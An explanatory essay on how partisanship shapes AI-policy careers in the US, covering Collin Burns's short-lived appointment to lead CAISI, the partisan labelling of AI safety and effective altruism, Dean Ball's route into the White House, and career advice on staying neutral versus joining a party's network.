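Collin Burns is an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, at Anthropic. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose him to direct CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, but within a week he no longer had the job.

The official account gives no reason for replacing Burns. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a report for the conservative Daily Signal, says Burns was still onboarding when the Commerce Department picked Chris Fall instead. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said Commerce had decided to move in a different direction.

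Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report in which sources said Burns started work on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday. Officials objected because he had worked at Anthropic, and some senior White House figures had not known in advance that Commerce had chosen him. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought the Anthropic connection was obviously the reason and called the decision "a dumb but predictable own goal".

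These accounts are compatible, since Commerce may have changed direction because the White House told it to. There is less evidence for the motive than the amount of coverage suggests, because MeriTalk was citing the Post when it reported that the White House removed Burns over Anthropic, and Ball was drawing an inference. Neither Mitchell's report nor the quoted passages from the Post mention a political donation by Burns.

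Anthropic had become a political liability only recently. According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), the standoff began earlier that year, when the company and the Pentagon failed to agree on how its AI could be used in classified settings. Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted use, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk, a label the government usually keeps for foreign adversaries. Burns had joined Anthropic more than a year earlier, when he could not have known that working there would become a partisan signal. Cutting his financial ties to the company didn't remove that signal. Ball said that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job.

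If the Post's sources are right, the White House objected to a company, so a record with no donations or partisan posts would have done very little for Burns. A powerful sponsor would probably have helped more. Commerce had apparently failed to win over senior people at the White House before he started, and a personal endorsement from a top official was the only reported way to get past a red flag.

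Fall had a safer background. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and later spent nearly four years at MITRE, a technology research nonprofit. But he resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, although the department's April statement simply called him the next director. Arvind Raman, who heads CAISI's parent institute, became acting director, and Commerce said it expected to name a permanent director within weeks.

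It had not done so by November, and the White House was taking a more direct role. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, around the time Burns lost the job, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

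By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Critics fear that politics will shape its findings. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring it more attention, and more money than its current $10 million a year. Applicants would be joining a technical agency that is now closer to the part of government that screens hardest for loyalty, though there is so far no evidence that the centre's engineers face the same tests as appointees.

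### How concern about AI risk gets a party label

In September 2026, a memo attacking effective altruism (EA) as a fringe, cult-like movement circulated in the White House. According to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, a Trump political adviser from outside the White House wrote it. The memo claimed that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the people who built the EA network. It accused the movement of putting foreigners before citizens and shrimp before families, a reference to some members' concern for animal welfare.

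Amodei says he isn't an effective altruist, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has said she doesn't identify with the term. This hasn't persuaded the White House and its allies, who think Anthropic employs too many Democrats and former Biden officials. A person can therefore be seen as a Democrat because of their employer, even if they have never supported the party.

Donations by colleagues strengthen the label. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations from Anthropic employees, worth more than $880,000, by the end of March 2026. Much of the money appeared to go to candidates who favoured stricter AI rules, such as the Democrats Alex Bores and Scott Wiener. Donors gave over $12,500 each on average, which implies there were only about 70 of them. As with the donors at USAID, we can infer little about their colleagues'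 politics from their giving.

Opponents combine such figures into larger claims. The Bull Moose Project, an America First group, describes a $43 billion "machine" of EA donors and people connected to Anthropic that funds left-of-center causes. According to the group's own summary of *The $43 Billion Machine*, donors had spent only $5.9 billion of this and pledged the other $37.8 billion. Political giving was just over $611 million, or about 1.4% of the total.

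AI safety advocates may have contributed to the problem. One argued in 2025 that the movement was careless to back Biden's executive order on AI, because an executive order is by definition not bipartisan. The advocate had wanted the movement to insist on co-sponsors from both parties for every bill it endorsed. The advocate also found Republican congressional staff open to reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and mostly waiting to hear the administration's position.

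Being conservative doesn't always prevent the label either. David Sacks, as Trump's AI czar, accused the AI safety group Humans First of being part of an EA campaign to turn conservatives against the AI industry. One member, who is both an effective altruist and a conservative, called this a misrepresentation.

Open ties to EA or AI safety do not seem to have been a bigger barrier than party during the Biden years, at least at senior levels. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* criticises the influence of people with links to Open Philanthropy, a major funder of EA and AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving. Some of those people held government posts under Biden, so the links had not disqualified them. The links became a liability later, when critics used them against these officials. One of the officials, Ben Buchanan,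 replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

The claim is more plausible under Trump, but nobody can yet separate the effect of EA ties from the effect of party. The administration's allies dislike EA partly because they associate it with Democrats, and no study compares candidates who differ only in party or only in EA ties. In Burns's case, an employer appears to have mattered more than party. Democrats can be hostile to EA too. One Democratic donor, who had invested in an AI company, told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

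### The dispute over self-censorship

One commenter on the LessWrong guide that Stein-Perlman reposted suggested that this caution could backfire, because some Republicans might find visible calculation more off-putting than the donation itself. The commenter wrote that weighing up the career risks and then not donating felt like stereotypically Democratic behaviour. The counterexample given was Richard Hanania, a political writer who says whatever he likes and has directly influenced policy on the right.

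Others replied that Hanania holds no government job and almost certainly couldn't get one from either party. They also suspected that his attacks on Trump had reduced his influence on the right, and they gave more weight to the many cases of people losing jobs over donations or public opinions than to the example of one unusual man. The first reader answered that someone inclined to censor himself would never have become so popular. That may be true, but another commenter pointed out that being widely read and serving in government are different goals.

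They also disagreed about how Republicans behave. One commenter insisted that Republican congressional staff plan their careers just as strategically as Democrats, but by instinct, while technical people in California need the rules written down because they come from a different culture. The first reader thought some conservatives would notice this difference, and guessed that people who hold back from donating after reading a guide are less likely than others to get a prominent Republican job.

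Even if that guess is right, holding back may not be what causes the damage. People who need a guide may already have fewer Republican friends and understand the culture less well. The reader conceded this and added that quietly following the advice might still be sensible. The objection is strongest at the interview stage. A candidate who has left no trace can pass a search of donations and posts, but then has to convince several interviewers of an enthusiasm that nothing in their past supports.

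## When is it better to join one party's network?

People who want a political appointment or a long career in Congress, and already know which party they prefer, are usually better off joining that party's network. People in the network hear about these jobs early and know others who will vouch for them. Staying neutral makes more sense for technical and civil service jobs, where party matters much less in hiring. The evidence is mostly advice from people in the field, plus a few well-documented careers.

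### Internships and campaigns

A congressional internship is often the first job that requires a newcomer to pick a party. An undergraduate applying for these internships wrote a guide to them for people interested in EA, and former interns reviewed it. The student warns that staffers rarely switch parties and so mostly know people in their own, which means contacts from a Republican office are unlikely to help much with getting a job in a Democratic one.

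The student gives three reasons to favour offices of one's own party. Staff there are more likely to make an offer to someone who shares their politics. An intern will probably enjoy the work more, build a more useful network and have a better chance of a permanent job. The choice also affects later openings in Congress and at partisan think tanks, as well as any future run for office.

Interning for a member of Congress from the other party is unlikely to do serious harm, especially for someone who grew up in the member's state or district. Offices prefer applicants with local ties, so a Democrat from a solidly Republican state can later explain that a Republican office was the main opening available. That explanation is believable for one summer, but probably not for three years on the member's staff. The internship is also useful outside the party, since think tanks and, to some extent,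 federal agencies value Hill experience.

Campaign work is a much stronger partisan signal. 80,000 Hours' *US electoral politics* recommends it to people who suit it, partly because many elected officials hire former campaign staff for legislative or executive jobs. Newcomers need no particular credentials and can quickly earn responsibility. But the article warns that political work "colours your public profile for life". Someone who has worked for a Republican will find it harder to work for a Democrat later, and vice versa, and their political work may also put off some think tanks.

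Campaign work can also change what a person wants. Someone who joins a campaign to reduce AI risk may come to care more about the party winning, and miss chances to work with the other side. 80,000 Hours therefore thinks people who are not very ideological may be better suited to the work.

### Dean Ball's route to the White House

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who criticised Collin Burns's removal from CAISI, rose through one party's network. He said in a podcast interview, Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball's *Scaling Laws* (2025), that he had been conservative since he was 18. According to Just Security's *Dean W. Ball*, he managed a state and local government programme at the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research centre, before joining the free-market Mercatus Center. While at Mercatus, he wrote Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy. Berkman Klein Center's *Dean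 Woodley Ball* lists a fellowship at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private AI governance, before his government job.

In April 2025 Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), where he led the drafting of Trump's AI Action Plan. He recalled that someone asked him to join and said the job would centre on writing the plan. *Dean Ball*, a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that lists him among its "AI Villains", is the only source that credits OSTP head Michael Kratsios with getting him the post. The profile also lists fellowships at two pro-Trump think tanks, the America First Policy Institute and the Heritage Foundation, but gives no dates, so they may have come after the White House job.

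The same profile shows how useful one think tank's network can be. Kratsios once sat on the board of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning think tank where Ball is now a fellow. Sophia Brown-Heidenreich, who used to direct FAI's AI policy team, became a senior adviser at CAISI. Seth Newkirk, a former FAI fellow, worked on presidential personnel at the White House before moving to the State Department. Burns came from Anthropic instead, but as the centre's director he would have faced closer scrutiny than an adviser whatever his background.

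Ball's writing also prepared him for the job. In *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, a Statecraft interview published after he left, he said he had done most of the research behind the plan before he joined. The White House moved too fast for staff to develop ideas there, so they had to arrive with theirs "fully baked". The personnel office's questions tested whether he could predict the president's position on an issue and argue convincingly for that prediction. One example he gave was common law liability for AI, which he had obviously never discussed with Trump. Someone who has spent years debating such questions with conservatives can answer them much more easily than someone who has avoided politics.

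He left in August 2025, after four months, because he thought others would be better at carrying out the plan and he wanted to be free to try out ideas in public. He told Frazier and colleagues that White House staff represent the president and must accept his positions even when they disagree. He then worked at the Foundation for American Innovation, and was due to join OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures on July 6, 2026, according to the foundation's *That Untravell'd World* (2026). His team works on subjects including catastrophic risk and relations between AI companies and governments. That August he launched the team's blog with the post *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026).

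Belonging to a party network doesn't seem to have stopped Dean Ball from speaking freely after he left government. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) describes him as a vocal critic of both the government and the AI industry.

### Is waiting to be called a poor plan?

Ball's career suggests a reason not to stay neutral while waiting for an offer. When a good post opens, officials want to fill it quickly and ask people they trust for names. Those people mostly know others in their own party, so nobody thinks of the neutral outsider, whose clean record then doesn't help. Ball did in a sense wait for an offer, but he had already spent years becoming someone worth recruiting.

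The LessWrong donation guide supports this, saying that good government roles mostly go to people already established in policy circles. The student-written internship guide describes a trap for junior people, who need contacts to get a policy job and a policy job to make contacts.

But we can't tell from one success how often the approach works, and nobody has counted the conservative AI writers whom the White House never called. Ball's party also won in 2024, and if it had lost, his record would probably have kept him out of the White House for four years. We also can't tell whether his contacts, knowledge or opinions mattered most. He had opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and supports overriding state AI laws, as the administration does. He was a conservative long before it helped his career, so we can learn little from his experience about people who would join a party only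 to get a job.

As a rough rule, joining a party's network is worth the loss of neutrality if it more than doubles someone's chance of an appointment while that party holds the presidency. This assumes that insiders can get appointments only under their own party, and that their party holds the presidency half the time. For example, an insider with a 10% chance under their own party and none under the other averages 5%. A neutral candidate with a 2% chance under either party does worse, while one with an 8% chance does better. These numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones, but the White House's loyalty screening suggests that neutral candidates' chances are closer to 2% than 8%.

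Joining a party's network makes more sense for work in Congress, because both parties always employ staff there. A Democratic aide can keep working under a Republican majority, although with less influence. A party network does little to help an applicant get an engineering job in the civil service, so there is no reason to take on the risk.

The answer also depends on how long the current loyalty tests last. In the comments on Neyman's appeal for Alex Bores, Marcus Abramovitch argued that a refusal to hire anyone who had ever donated to a Democrat would be a first, and that people shouldn't assume it will become common. If he is right, open partisans are giving up fewer job opportunities than they fear. Dicentra thought such checks could intensify.

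Someone who expects the most important decisions about AI to come before the next president takes office in January 2029 also has less reason to keep their options open with both parties, because a job that only becomes available then may come too late. That strengthens the case for Republicans to join their party's network now. Democrats with the same expectation may do better in Congress, state government or a campaign, where 80,000 Hours says a newcomer can start contributing within months.

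### AI companies hire from both parties

AI companies also want people with party connections, so partisans can find work there when they leave government. In November 2026, OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, Trump's former Army secretary, for a new role on using AI in national security (Carter, 2026, *OpenAI hires ex-Army Secretary Dan Driscoll two months after Pentagon exit*). Anthropic added a senior policy figure from Trump's first term to its board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term*. It also uses lobbying firms with ties to each party.

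Both companies hire Democrats too. OpenAI recruited Ann O'Leary, a former adviser to Hillary Clinton and chief of staff to Gavin Newsom, to lead its global policy work (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job*, 2026). It later hired Jessica Schumer, a former Obama administration official and the daughter of Senator Chuck Schumer. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI hires Chuck Schumer’s daughter as lead government outreach during regulatory talks* reports that other technology companies made similar moves as a Democratic House became a real prospect. The Revolving Door Project counts at least four former Biden officials at Anthropic, which also pays the Trump-linked lobbying firm Ballard Partners.

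These companies hire people from both parties, many of them openly partisan. They need some staff whom Republicans trust and others whom Democrats trust, and a neutral expert may not be trusted by either. But the people in these reports had already held senior posts or built a public reputation. We can't tell from their hiring whether a junior campaign worker would be in similar demand, or how much the companies hired these people for their expertise rather than their party ties.

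Partisan hires can also cause trouble for the employer. Katie Miller, a pro-Trump activist married to the White House adviser Stephen Miller, called OpenAI "Woke AI" after it hired O'Leary. OpenAI's head of marketing replied that she was a longtime Republican herself and pointed to co-founder Greg Brockman's $25 million pro-Trump donation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CMO responds to woke AI accusations*. Anthropic has drawn similar complaints for hiring former Biden officials. A partisan's contacts may therefore become less valuable to a company when the other party takes power.

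### Ways of working with both parties

Some fellowships let people work in Congress without first joining a party. TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, planned to have ten fellows in each party's offices in January 2026. The equal split helps the programme stay on good terms with both parties, but each fellow still works for one side. The same is true of the fellows whom Horizon, which is nonpartisan, places in Congress.

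A fellow can probably remain employable by the other party if the job looks like a technical placement. She can truthfully explain that a nonpartisan programme funded her for a fixed term and that she worked on a technical subject such as AI testing standards. It helps if she stays away from the member's campaign, gets to know the other party's committee staff and then takes a neutral job, perhaps at the Congressional Research Service.

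This explanation gets weaker if she accepts a permanent job with the member, and probably stops working if she joins the campaign. It may never satisfy the Presidential Personnel Office. An even split of placements between the parties doesn't show how many fellows later went to work for the other party.

Open partisans can still have friends and advisers in the other party. When Ball started at OSTP, he sought out former staff from every administration back to Bill Clinton's second term, according to Statecraft. He could learn how the office worked from Democrats without pretending to agree with them. Private conversations like these also leave no public record for a screener to find.

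Looking for co-sponsors in both parties creates similar contacts. The advocate who wanted every bill to have co-sponsors from both parties also objected that Biden's executive order made companies report safety tests but did not stop them from releasing a model that had done badly on them. Closing that gap required further laws, and the advocate thought that bypassing Congress had made them harder to pass.

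Another commenter replied that Congress had seemed unlikely to act soon, which made executive action attractive. The order had drawn attention to safety testing, and a company that must report bad results has a strong reason to fix them. The advocate's group had tried to prepare bills for a crisis, when Congress might suddenly want them. This approach is slower, but a staffer who negotiates such a bill with a counterpart in the other party gains a useful contact without weakening their standing in their own party.

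### A neutral field or partisans on both sides

The AI safety field could ask everyone to stay neutral, or it could encourage committed Republicans and Democrats to work within their own parties. Neutrality makes it harder for opponents to tie the field to one party. But one writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that people who rarely discuss politics in public come to understand the US government poorly and neglect research that depends on that understanding. The writer still thinks most members of the movement should stay nonpartisan, but wants more room for a minority to do political work.

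Working within both parties helps because support for AI safety doesn't divide neatly between them. 80,000 Hours points out in *US electoral politics* that California Democrat Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 and fellow Democrat Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman with a master's degree in AI, has chaired the House's bipartisan AI task force. So each party has members a trusted colleague might persuade.

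The main problem is that the field has far more people on one side. Commenters on the forum essay noted that EA is politically homogeneous. One imagined a community with an 80–20 split, in which members of the smaller group would post four times as often to balance the discussion. Another thought an even balance was hopeless. Posting more can't fix the imbalance in jobs. If 80 Democrats and 20 Republicans each joined their own party's network, the field would have four Democratic insiders for every Republican one, and critics would have more evidence that it was a Democratic project. It therefore seems better for sincere Republicans to work openly as Republicans, for some Democrats to do the same in their party, and for many others to stay neutral.

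Partisan outreach can also alienate people outside the party. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*, geoffreymiller (2025) shared on LessWrong a speech that tried to start from its conservative audience's existing values. He reported good questions and follow-up from conservative media. But Kaj Sotala, a commenter who liked the goal, thought much of the talk demonised anyone who builds AI. A speech like this can alienate engineers whose help the field needs, even if it wins over its audience.

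A third option might be to form a separate bipartisan network. Readers of the donation guide shared by Stein-Perlman discussed whether a few hundred people who backed AI safety candidates in both parties could become known in Washington as a distinct group. One thought a single prominent news story might be enough to make them known. Another doubted that giving to both parties would ever become common, because most people care more about party loyalty than about any one issue.

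Some people reject neutrality on moral grounds. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum called stopping Trump the most important task in the world, citing harm to AI governance, foreign aid and democracy. The critic also said nobody could coherently support both EA and Trump. Others replied that even EA's full resources would probably not have changed the 2024 election, and that trying would have antagonised Trump. One researcher who had looked into the question thought such work could still compete with top donation opportunities, because even a small chance of success was worth so much.

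In a discussion of *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, one commenter argued that avoiding the left had already done harm by making it easier for people worried about safety to join AI companies and help them race, instead of opposing them from outside. Another commenter wanted to keep AI safety from becoming as polarised as climate change.

The moral objection is a good reason for some people to oppose an administration openly, since many of them would refuse to work for it anyway, but it is less persuasive as a rule for the whole field. If a party in power is dangerous, it matters more that the field has some people its officials will listen to, and those people can't also lead the opposition.

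### What this means for three people

Hannah, a hypothetical 20-year-old student from Ohio, wants to work on AI policy but has no strong party loyalty. She can apply for summer internships with Ohio members of Congress from either party, because she can later explain the choice by her home-state connection. In the meantime, she should avoid political donations and campaign work, and write about policy without attacking either side. A fellowship after graduation would let her see more of Congress. She should choose a party before accepting a permanent staff job, because staying neutral after that would rule out most of the careers she might want in Congress.

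Luke is a lifelong Republican who can't imagine working for a Democrat. Staying neutral would only keep open jobs he doesn't want, so he should join a Republican office, campaign or think tank and write openly about AI from a conservative point of view. He can also donate, as Stein-Perlman's reposted guide advises for people like him, but only to Republicans who don't oppose Trump. He should still get to know Democratic staff, since he may need Democratic votes for a bill. A committed Democrat could follow the same plan, but would probably have to wait until at least 2029 for a political appointment.

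Ruth is a senior engineer who tests AI models at a large company and wants to do the same work for the government. She doesn't need to join a party, and an old $50 donation probably won't matter much for a technical post. She would do better to publish her methods and offer to explain them to staff from both parties. If she later wants to run a centre like CAISI, she will need a powerful sponsor in the administration. She should look for one before she leaves her company, since the White House may object to her employer even if she has stayed neutral.
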